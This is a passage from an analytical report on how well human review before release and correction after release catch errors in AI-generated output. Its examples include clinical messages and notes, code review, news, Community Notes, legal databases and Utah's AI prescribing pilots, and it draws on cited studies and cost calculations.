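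NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that turnaround was 6.76% faster with AI drafts of replies to patients, a saving of about 20 seconds a message, even though staff took slightly more steps in the inbox. These figures imply that turnaround without drafts was about five minutes, so "turnaround" must be close to the time staff spend handling a message. Patients commonly wait hours or days for an answer, and saving 20 seconds makes no difference to that wait.

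Even the saving in work could easily disappear. If the 19.4% refers to messages that got a reply, staff used about four drafts for every 100 messages. At 20 seconds saved per draft, that is nearly 80 seconds, and staff would lose all of it by glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for less than a second. They may have learned to ignore the drafts, which would waste less time but also make them less likely to notice a useful one.

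The simplest remedy is to draft replies only to messages likely to need one, which NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* lists as a possible improvement. This would leave fewer drafts to check without weakening the gate, since an unsent draft can't mislead a patient.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, an earlier study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, measured reading time and reply time separately. With AI drafts, physicians spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. By these measures the drafts added time, but the physicians valued them as a compassionate starting point, and some of the longer replies may have been better.

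*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened, perhaps because a draft spares them from starting with a blank page. A hospital that surveys its staff about burden shouldn't report the answers as hours saved.

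### Can editing take longer than writing?

Dartmouth reported in a July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. It based this on an analysis of 146,000 patient portal conversations. However, nobody timed any editing, and the announcement lists that as future work.

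In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) inferred the amount of editing by comparing replies clinicians had written themselves with AI drafts replying to the same messages. Another model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as text to add, and unmatched draft content counted as text to delete.

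The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and tested on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. The hospital didn't allow the models to draft replies to live messages, so no clinician in the study had to decide whether a draft was good enough to send.

The best models would have cut clinicians' edits by 25–26%. Using a colleague's reply as the draft would have cut them by only 24%. A colleague's reply is presumably acceptable in most cases, so differences in style or judgment account for much of the editing this method measures. In practice, people often accept drafts that differ from what they would have written. Many of the physicians in Biro's experiment did so even when the draft was faulty.

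The number of edits is also a poor measure of how long checking takes. Deleting a paragraph of needless advice takes seconds. In the Dartmouth study, one AI draft suggested a change of diet to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The edit is one sentence long, but the physician first had to realise that the draft should have asked about pregnancy.

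Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks a clinician who has to edit 75% of a message may be slower than one who starts from scratch. He thinks the share needs to fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. Both figures are guesses, but reasonable ones from someone who does this work. The UC San Diego logs give some support to the idea that drafts can slow clinicians down, and they are better evidence for it than the 146,000 conversations.

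### What the editing time pays for

Some editing time goes to improving drafts rather than correcting errors. Of the 30 UC Irvine clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 25 described making drafts more complete or more precise for their specialty. A neurosurgeon had to make sure the history recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. Rheumatologists added whether a disease was at low, moderate or high activity. One clinician changed "black stool" to "melena", the medical term.

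Some of this work would remain even if the drafts contained no errors. The neurosurgeon would have to satisfy the insurer with or without a scribe, so attributing those minutes to the gate would overstate the time it takes to catch mistakes. Other edits are needed only because of the scribe, such as shortening a wordy draft or moving a diagnosis out of the section for what the patient said.

A clinician trimming sentences and adding billing details may also have less attention left to notice a wrong dose. The interviews can't show whether this happens, but an experiment could test it by giving some reviewers a tidy draft and others a wordy one, with the same errors planted in both.

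### Twice as many changes to review

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A developer proposes a change to the code, a colleague can comment on it or approve it, and the company then merges it into the product. The review system stores every comment and the time of each step.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

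The number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company handled the difference mainly by having AI programs do more of the reviewing.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
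| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval, like an unedited clinical note, could mean that the reviewer found no problems or that they didn't read closely. But careful reading takes time, so people with twice as many changes to review probably read each one less closely than before.

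Waiting times rose and then recovered. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from the first code to the merge or rejection. For merged changes that a person had commented on, that figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The queue formula predicts that reviewers near full capacity will fall far behind if their workload doubles. The company avoided this by letting more changes skip the queue for human review, so its overall waiting time improved without human review getting any faster.

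After the mandate, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more comments, but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, calculated from timestamps, so it can't be converted into minutes of expert work. A reviewer might have spent the extra hours studying the code or doing something else.

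### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

With less human review, the share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier merged changes, fell slightly. Reverts might have been expected to rise if many more faults were getting through, so one could conclude that the missing review had been achieving little.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it, so the revert rate can stay the same while faults increase. Suppose 2% of merged changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 1%. If weaker review doubles the faulty share to 4%, but developers find and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes because they read less code, the revert rate is still 1%. Bloomberg's 36 corrections were hard to interpret for the same reason.

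With three times as many changes, even a steady revert rate means three times as many reverts, each of which disrupts someone's work. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He et al. couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

The researchers looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the same part of the codebase within a week. These were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written changes than after others, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers were probably just busier. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers couldn't link a fix to the lines it repaired.

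He and his colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. Their measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. A clinic that judged its scribe by the number of amended notes would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because a faulty note has no equivalent of the crash that sometimes exposes faulty code.

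### Signs of fatigue over time

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows the same decline in the thoroughness of review, in code from 224 organisations. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% from early 2024. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes made with AI. An organisation that tracked only whether changes were reviewed would have noticed little of this decline.

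Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention because AI-written changes tend to be longer and AI reviewers may already have pointed out the obvious problems. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little history in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were saving their attention for the riskiest changes.

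These records can't show whether people stopped commenting because they were tired, had no time, had grown to trust the software, or were reviewing better code. None of the studies used planted errors, so they can't show whether the catch rate fell or by how much.

Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. Nearly all the newsrooms treated human oversight as their main safeguard, and several interviewees said it was under strain. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll, an Indian news site, said that editors had to check AI-assisted copy very closely, though they would previously have been comfortable publishing similar text, and that this was tiring them. Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review.

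A limit like Scroll's protects editors' attention but reduces volume or adds waiting time. It's a sensible response, but a newsroom could more easily set the right limit if it knew how many items an editor could check before the catch rate began to fall. Few newsrooms seem to be trying to find this out. Sharma cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI, and 42% reported saving time.

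Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, warned that review can become a formality, because an editor can easily skip the source excerpts that an AI tool supplies and end up with a nearly finished story. Her warning doesn't establish how often this happens. Scroll's experience suggests that careful checking tires people, which could well lead them to stop checking carefully, as Krizova fears, but interviews at a single point in time can't show that it does.

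### Does checking get easier with practice?

Writing with AI seems to get faster with practice. At the company studied by He and colleagues, developers proposed about 1.5 times as many changes three months after they began using AI, and twice as many after nine months. New models came out over the same period, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these contributed to the gain. Human review showed no similar gain, though reviewers had just as long to get used to AI-written code.

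Some of the UC Irvine clinicians had learned how to get better drafts. One found that the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said aloud that a test was meant to confirm it. Giving the scribe this extra detail aloud reduces later corrections, but it moves some of the work into the appointment, where a log of documentation time won't record it. It also doesn't make the clinician better at spotting errors. Most of the 30 clinicians had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so the sample probably missed people who gave up because they found the checking too tiresome.

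Experience can also lose its value. Rachel Andrew manages a team of writers who edit and publish technical documentation for Google's Chrome browser. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, she writes that engineers used to send in drafts that might be badly written but were generally accurate, and the editors made them readable. An experienced editor could usually tell when a writer didn't know the subject.

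Drafts can now look polished and still be wrong. An engineer may ask an AI tool to tidy the prose and miss that it has also altered some code. The editors have to check that functions exist and quotations are real, which takes more people with more knowledge of the subject. Andrew gives no times or error counts. Chrome has so far avoided a serious incident, according to Andrew, who still dreads being the one who eventually approves a bad page.

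Her account shows why the person who saves time with AI may be a poor judge of how much work it creates for others. The engineer finishes the draft sooner, but the editors have more to check. Similarly, the software company measured success by merged changes, while the burden fell on reviewers. To find the total time a gate takes, an organisation would have to add up the hours of everyone who handles the document, including those who receive it only after someone else has called it finished.

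## What corrections repair after release

Readers can also find errors in a finished document, and if they find them early enough, a correction may undo most of the harm. The share of the loss that correction avoids, *r* in the cost formula, depends on four steps: someone notices the error, the organisation corrects it before people act on it, the correction reaches the people who saw the original, and it changes what they believe or do.

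If each step succeeds 70% of the time, corrections fully repair only about 24% of errors. The table follows 1,000 escaped errors.

| Step | Errors that get through it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | 700 |
| The correction comes in time | 490 |
| It reaches those who saw the original | 343 |
| It changes what they believe or do | 240 |

Raising the success rate of any one of these steps to 90% would bring the total to 309. But if one step succeeds only 10% of the time, corrections can repair at most 100 of the 1,000, however well the other steps work.

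With an *r* of 0.24 and the earlier example's other figures, adding a review that catches a third of errors is worth $12.83 a draft. That is much closer to its value when correction avoids 10% of the loss ($15.17) than when it avoids 90% ($1.83). The real *r* could be higher than the share of full repairs, because a correction that reaches half the readers still avoids some of the loss. It could also be lower if the most harmful errors are the hardest to notice.

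### Patients who read their own notes

Patients are well placed to notice errors in clinical notes because they were at the visit and know their own history. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems in 2017, before AI scribes were in use. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, not counting typos. Of those, 42.3% (about one in 11 of all 22,889 readers) called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

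The 21.1% is a share of readers, not of notes, and half the readers had read four or more notes. Among those who had read only one, 9.9% had found a mistake, which is closer to a rate per note. Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded. The researchers didn't check the reported mistakes against the records, so some may have been disagreements with the doctor.

Patients could immediately identify many of the very serious mistakes. A pianist who had come in about hand pain read in the notes that there was none. Others found the wrong eye listed for surgery, another patient's history, or an examination they said had never happened. Fox and colleagues also found invented examinations in AI-drafted notes, so patients could catch some of the errors that AI scribes make.

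Medical knowledge also seems to help patients spot mistakes. Among those who worked in health care, 30.9% had found a mistake, compared with 19.4% of everyone else. Their notes are unlikely to contain that many more errors, so the other patients probably missed many. Health workers may also have read more notes or been stricter about what counts as a mistake.

Some errors are invisible to almost any reader. A patient can't tell that a note misstates the doctor's reason for choosing a drug if the doctor never explained it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the example of a note that omits a patient's mention of breathlessness, so the next clinician may not know it was discussed. The patient could notice this omission only by reading the note and remembering the conversation, and otherwise the error remains.

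### Reporting an error and getting it fixed

Many people who notice an error don't report it. In the Swedish survey *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of patients who found an error or omission in their record did nothing about it. At that rate, corrections that depend on patients would miss about two in five errors even if patients noticed every one.

Patients who report an error may not get it corrected. One patient in Bell's survey told a nurse about feeling faint, then read in their note that they had denied any lightheadedness. They called the cardiology department but never heard back, and the note wasn't corrected. Another said it took months to correct information about whether they could have surgery. Other patients had errors fixed quickly, including one whose note wrongly said they didn't carry a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast and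 ovarian cancer.

An easy way to report errors probably helps. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examined 1,655 comments patients left in their records, and 590 of them (35.7%) pointed out errors or missing information or disagreed with the record. Many stated a correction that a clinician can check in seconds, such as that the injured foot was the left one, not the right.

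Newspapers have done much worse. A researcher writing for Nieman Lab studied factual errors reported to ten daily papers and found that 97% went uncorrected, so *r* for those errors could hardly have been above 0.03. Yet most US newspaper editors and reporters believed that detected errors were always corrected. The study is old, but it's a good reason not to accept an organisation's own account of how well it corrects mistakes.

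### How long a correction takes

The best timing data come from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts. These corrections must themselves pass a gate, because X shows a note to everyone only if other volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Notes take hours to pass that gate. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post's publication to its first helpful note, and a mean of 65.7 hours because some notes came very late. Once written, a note took a median of 6.2 hours to earn a helpful rating. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median wait of 6 to 7 hours for the first note, and about the same from note to verdict. Only 10.1% of the health notes ever earned a helpful rating.

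Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts dropped by 46% after a note was attached, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Miller and colleagues work on the system at SpaceXAI, but other researchers led both studies. The University of Rochester describes a study that compared posts whose notes had just reached the threshold for display with posts whose notes had just missed it. People were 32% more likely to delete their post if the note was public. Since the two groups were otherwise similar, the public note was probably the cause.

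How much a note reduces total reposts depends on how much of the sharing is still to come when it appears. Suppose a note cuts later reposts by 46%. It reduces the total by 37% if a fifth of the reposts would have happened before it appeared, but by only 9% if four fifths would have.

Many false posts never get a visible note. The think tank ISD sampled widely shared false claims about the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton and found that only 10% received a note, which took an average of 46 hours to appear. Even if each note had cut the total sharing of its post by 62%, notes would have prevented only about 6% of the sharing of these claims, assuming all the claims would otherwise have spread equally.

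Coverage has probably improved since X began letting AI programs propose notes in September 2025. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86%. The most active AI writer, built by SpaceXAI, was first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed a note. But people still rate the notes, and that is no quicker. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a median time to verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. X could avoid this wait by showing notes before they are rated, but unchecked corrections easily go wrong, as lawyers' hurried corrections to briefs have shown.

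A correction may also not last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X had displayed later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were especially likely to. It may have been right to remove some of them, but when an accurate note disappeared, anyone who found the post afterwards saw the error without the correction.

### Who sees it

A correction's reach depends heavily on whether people share it on social media, according to News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019). It cites 2018 research in which older people and self-identified liberals tended to share corrective information more than others did. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many of a news story's readers later see its correction.

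Surveys give a rough idea of how many people who see a false claim also see a correction. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports that, on average, fewer than half of those who had seen a rumour from early in the COVID-19 pandemic had also seen a fact-check of it. Fact-checks usually come from someone other than the source of the rumour, so a newspaper that corrects a story where it first appeared may reach a larger share of the people who saw the original.

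An older survey by the American Press Institute asked people who got news on Twitter (now X) how they had learned that a tweet was false. Of those who reported seeing a false tweet, 43% said the same source had later corrected it. This almost certainly overstates the reach of corrections, because people who never learned that a tweet was false wouldn't have known to report it.

Scientific papers are easier to track. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* compared how much attention retracted papers and their retraction notices received. Of 168 popular papers, 156 drew more attention than their notices, and ten of the notices drew none. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose these papers for their popularity, but errors in popular papers also reach the most readers.

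Readers who go back to a corrected document may still not learn of the error. A study of more than 3,000 corrected papers, presented at a conference of the science editors' association EASE (2025), found that most of the databases and literature tools checked did not show that the papers had been corrected.

A publisher may also prefer to correct errors silently to avoid losing readers' trust. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) reports that people who see a correction understand the facts better but trust the outlet less.

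An organisation can reach readers with a correction much more easily when it knows who has the document. A court filing goes to a short list of parties, and a clinic can write to the two doctors who received a referral letter. Bloomberg could take down a faulty summary in seconds, but it had no comparable way to find the people who had already read it.

### What people go on believing

People often keep using information after reading that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with 74 students in Australia. Each student read 12 pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article said that someone had started a bushfire deliberately. The second article had three versions. One did not correct this claim, one gave lightning as the cause without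 mentioning arson, and one mentioned the arson report and ruled it out before giving lightning as the cause.

The students then answered questions that tested whether they still relied on the original claim, such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire. A higher score means they relied on the claim more.

| Second article | Reliance on the original claim (0 to 1) | Answers that mentioned the change of cause |
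|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | Not applicable |
| New cause only | 0.55 | 32% |
| Old claim, its withdrawal and the new cause | 0.49 | 53% |

Repeating the old claim worked better than leaving it out, even though it made people more likely to remember that claim. The usual explanation is that readers update their beliefs more reliably when they see the old and new versions side by side. But the longer correction also said that arson had been ruled out, and this explicit denial may account for some of the improvement.

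The better wording lowered the score by 0.21 from 0.70, but it removed more than 30% of the error's effect, because people who had never read about arson would not score zero. Many of them would favour punishing arsonists anyway. If they would have scored 0.40, the better correction removed 70% of the effect and the other removed half. If they would have scored 0.20, the figures are 42% and 30%. This experiment had no such group, but others do, and according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, corrections often fail to bring reliance down to the level of people who never saw the claim.

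Advice on corrections often includes giving readers a new explanation to replace the old one, but the evidence for this is less consistent. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) repeated a classic experiment online with 78 people, who read 15 messages about a warehouse fire. The sixth message suggested that badly stored paint and gas cylinders had caused the fire, and for some readers the thirteenth said there had been no paint or gas cylinders. This correction clearly reduced mentions of paint and gas. Some readers were also told that the real cause was arson. Earlier experiments had usually found that adding a new explanation helped further, but the results of this one were inconclusive.

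A correction to a clinical note would be better if it stated the error as well as the new fact, for example, "The earlier version of this note listed no drug allergies. That was wrong. The patient is allergic to penicillin." If the note only shows an updated allergy list, a doctor who remembers the old list may not realise that it has changed.

The effect probably matters less for documents that people consult each time they act. A pharmacist who opens the current allergy list before dispensing a drug doesn't need to revise a memory. The effect matters more for a news story or a summary of a patient's history, which people read once and then reason from. The experiments also tested people soon after they had read both versions, but a real correction may arrive days later, when the reader has forgotten where the first claim came from.

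### Copies that the correction misses

A correction usually changes one document, but the error may already be in several others. Sorin and Klang write that text from a signed clinical note can end up in later notes, referrals, billing codes, disease registries and the input to other AI tools. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, and an AI summary of the record can then repeat it. They offer an argument rather than measurements, and call for studies that follow errors from the visit through every later use.

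One patient in Bell's survey reported that a note recorded their history of DCIS, an early and non-invasive form of breast cancer, as "disseminated cancer", and that another physician then offered condolences. Another patient said they had been sober for six years, but new doctors kept reading in the record that the patient drank socially. Correcting the original note would not change what those doctors had already written in their own notes.

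Legal databases have had the same problem with invented cases. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, he attached a copy of one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermarked warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake case, with live links from its citations that led to other fake cases. Within days, both replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer.

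That correction worked well. Three years later, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the danger of invented cases. Librarians and lawyers were watching closely, and the publishers had only two databases to fix. The judge had also labelled the case as fake, so nobody needed to investigate whether it was real.

Lexis and Westlaw now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations, though Westlaw's can take a day or two to appear. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with a warning and Westlaw had 797. Both have also sometimes linked a fake citation to a real, unrelated case at the same volume and page, which makes the fake look more credible. Two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in 2025, but withdrawal is only a partial repair if a database still displays the text without a warning.

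Copies on the open web are harder to fix because nobody is responsible for all of them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched a large collection of web pages for the errors behind 1,764 official corrections to EU laws. At least 124 of the errors (7.0%) were still there, although a further check lowered the count to about 116. Of the 124, 113 were on pages outside the EU's own websites. The true share could be higher, since the search covered only one collection and at most five pages were read for each correction.

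The same study looked for errors in internet standards, the technical documents that programmers follow. For 60 verified errors, the researchers found the faulty passage on pages collected more than a month after someone had reported the error. They found the corrected text for only two of the 60. Companies train language models on collections of pages like these, so a model could learn the error and repeat it in new drafts.

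Letting anyone edit a site doesn't ensure that errors get fixed. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that 32.9% of problematic citations to retracted papers were still uncorrected when the researchers collected their data.

### When correction works well

Correction works best when there are few copies, someone finds the error quickly, the organisation knows who has seen it, and people can still reverse decisions based on it. One patient in Bell's survey had a pathology summary that listed two cancerous lymph nodes and a detailed report that listed three. The physician had read only the summary, and changed the treatment plan after the patient pointed out the discrepancy. The correction reached the right reader at once because the patient spoke directly to the person making the decision.

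Two invented cases show how much the conditions matter. In the first, a referral letter lists the wrong knee. The patient reads it the same evening, and the only other reader is a physiotherapist who will see the patient next week. In the second, a news outlet sends a false alert to a million phones.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Referral letter | Phone alert |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | 80% | 95% |
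| The correction comes in time | 95% | 20% |
| It reaches those who saw the original | 95% | 30% |
| It changes what they believe or do | 95% | 70% |
| All four | 69% | 4% |

The alert's error is more likely to be noticed because a million people see it, but most of them will have read it, and perhaps shared it, before the outlet can respond. With the last row as *r* and the other figures from the earlier example, a review that catches a third of errors is worth about $5 per letter and $16 per alert.

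An organisation can improve some of these chances without checking more drafts. A clinic could record who has received each note, send readers a link to the current version instead of a copy, and ask patients to read their notes before a planned operation. These measures would help when a note names the wrong knee, but they would do little when a nurse gives a drug ten minutes after the doctor signs the note, because the patient won't have had time to read it.

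## Pilots that combine the two designs

Reviewers miss errors, and later corrections fix only some of them, so several organisations now check output both before and after release. One approach is to start with strict pre-release checks and loosen them as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions written by AI.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of AI Policy can suspend a state rule for a company that wants to test a product. Under one such arrangement, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system treats mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer questions about their health, and the system then recommends a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company says the system can choose only from preapproved options, according to ASCO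 AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Checking moves from before release to after it in three stages. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different account from the press.

| Stage | Press accounts | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check before release | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
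| 2. Check after release | Physicians review prescriptions daily, for about 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| 3. Sample after release | Physicians review a sample weekly | Auditors review at least 10% monthly, and every adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The state may be describing its general model for such pilots rather than Nolla's exact terms. The company's proposal sets the safeguards and testing protocols, and the signed contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes that proposal binding.

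According to press accounts, the first stage ends after a fixed number of patients. According to the state, a company can apply to leave that stage only if physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The state's criterion is better because a count of patients doesn't show how well the system treated them.

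A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription before it is released.

Acne is a sensible place to try this because a day of using the wrong cream rarely does much harm. A physician who finds the mistake the next day can still prevent most of the loss, and with *r* that high, a gate adds little. The Utah Office of AI Policy applies similar reasoning to all its pilots, and is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

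The agreement also addresses the problem that an organisation checks too little when others bear the loss. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This resembles the combination Shavell favoured of a safety standard before release and the threat of a lawsuit afterwards.

### What 100 clean cases can establish

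If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent cases would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So after 100 cases with no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is still about 3% at 95% confidence. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
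|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A 3% limit may be good enough for choosing between two acne creams, but it would be far too high for an error that could kill someone.

The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only a third, as in Biro's experiment, the error rate could be as high as about 9% even when they report no errors in 100 cases. If two physicians review each case, each independently catches a third of the errors, and either can object, the upper limit is about 5%.

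If physicians approved every recommendation in the first stage, that might even be a bad sign. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. At 96%, physicians should disagree about four times in 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreements is less than 2%. Approval of everything would mean that either the system had improved or the physicians weren't looking closely.

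The hard-stop condition is weaker than it sounds, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. Suppose 5 of the first 100 patients should trigger one. A system that misses 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. Simulated patients could test the hard-stop rules hundreds of times without risk, and the state says outside auditors will stress-test them. But a rule can act only on information the system has, so a pregnancy rule will miss a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant.

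In the last stage, sample size matters more than the percentage audited. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% audit covers 100 of them and gives the same 3% limit every month. If it writes 200, the audit covers 20, and a month with no errors found is compatible with an error rate of 14%. A random 10% sample also contains only about a tenth of the errors, so patients and pharmacists would have to notice the rest.

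### Results from the refill pilot

In an older Utah pilot, which already has results, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 common medicines since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the plan, in which the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before release and the next 1,000 afterwards.

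The original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, and the state later improved it by requiring 250 in each group. If 250 clean cases were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have 25, and the error rate in any one of them could still be 11%. With 250 clean cases in one group, the limit is 1.2%.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office had no robust evidence of benefit either.

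Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months, when physicians still checked every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a person.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 |

Physicians asked for more information when they disagreed with a renewal, and thought the AI had been too cautious when they disagreed with an escalation. They judged that about 25 of the 100 requests needed a person, and the AI escalated about three quarters of those.

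Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, though the reviewing physician approved only 91% of renewals. The difference comes from a second physician, who looked at the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. By that standard, the AI escalated about 90% of the requests that needed a person.

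An organisation that wants to catch rare errors should let either reviewer stop a release, but the 97% figure counts a release as approved if either reviewer approved it. That figure may still be the fairer measure of the AI, since the second physician usually thought the first had been too strict. The choice between 97% and 91% could decide when a gate opens, because only the higher figure would meet a 95% benchmark.

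The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* takes a better approach by expecting companies to publish both how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. If two physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, an AI that matches one of them 91% of the time is doing about as well as the other physician.

Doctronic's own physicians made all these judgments by reviewing the AI's work rather than deciding independently. The state has started an independent review.

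The AI completes far fewer requests than you would expect from the 72% figure. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to data journalists obtained from the state, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Some requests may have failed for reasons unrelated to the AI's clinical judgment, such as an identity check. But a clinic that planned for the AI to handle 72% of its refills could find that it handles far fewer.

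### Sending the riskiest items to review

Escalation is a form of routing, in which an organisation reviews some outputs before release and lets others go. The cost formula gives the rule for each item. It should go to a reviewer if

p·s·[(1 − r)L + k] > c

where every quantity is now an estimate for that item instead of an average over all of them.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts have a 21% chance of a consequential error and the other 800 have a 1% chance, for an average of 5%. As in the earlier example, an uncorrected error costs $1,000, a correction costs $10 and avoids 10% of the loss, and reviewers catch a third of errors. A $10 review is then worthwhile for any draft with a risk above 3.3%.

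| Drafts reviewed | Cost of review | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $10,000 | $15,170 | $5,170 |
| The 200 risky drafts | $2,000 | $12,740 | $10,740 |
| 200 drafts, only half of them risky | $2,000 | $6,670 | $4,670 |

Perfect routing doubles the net gain. But if the risk scores miss half the risky drafts, routing is slightly worse than reviewing everything.

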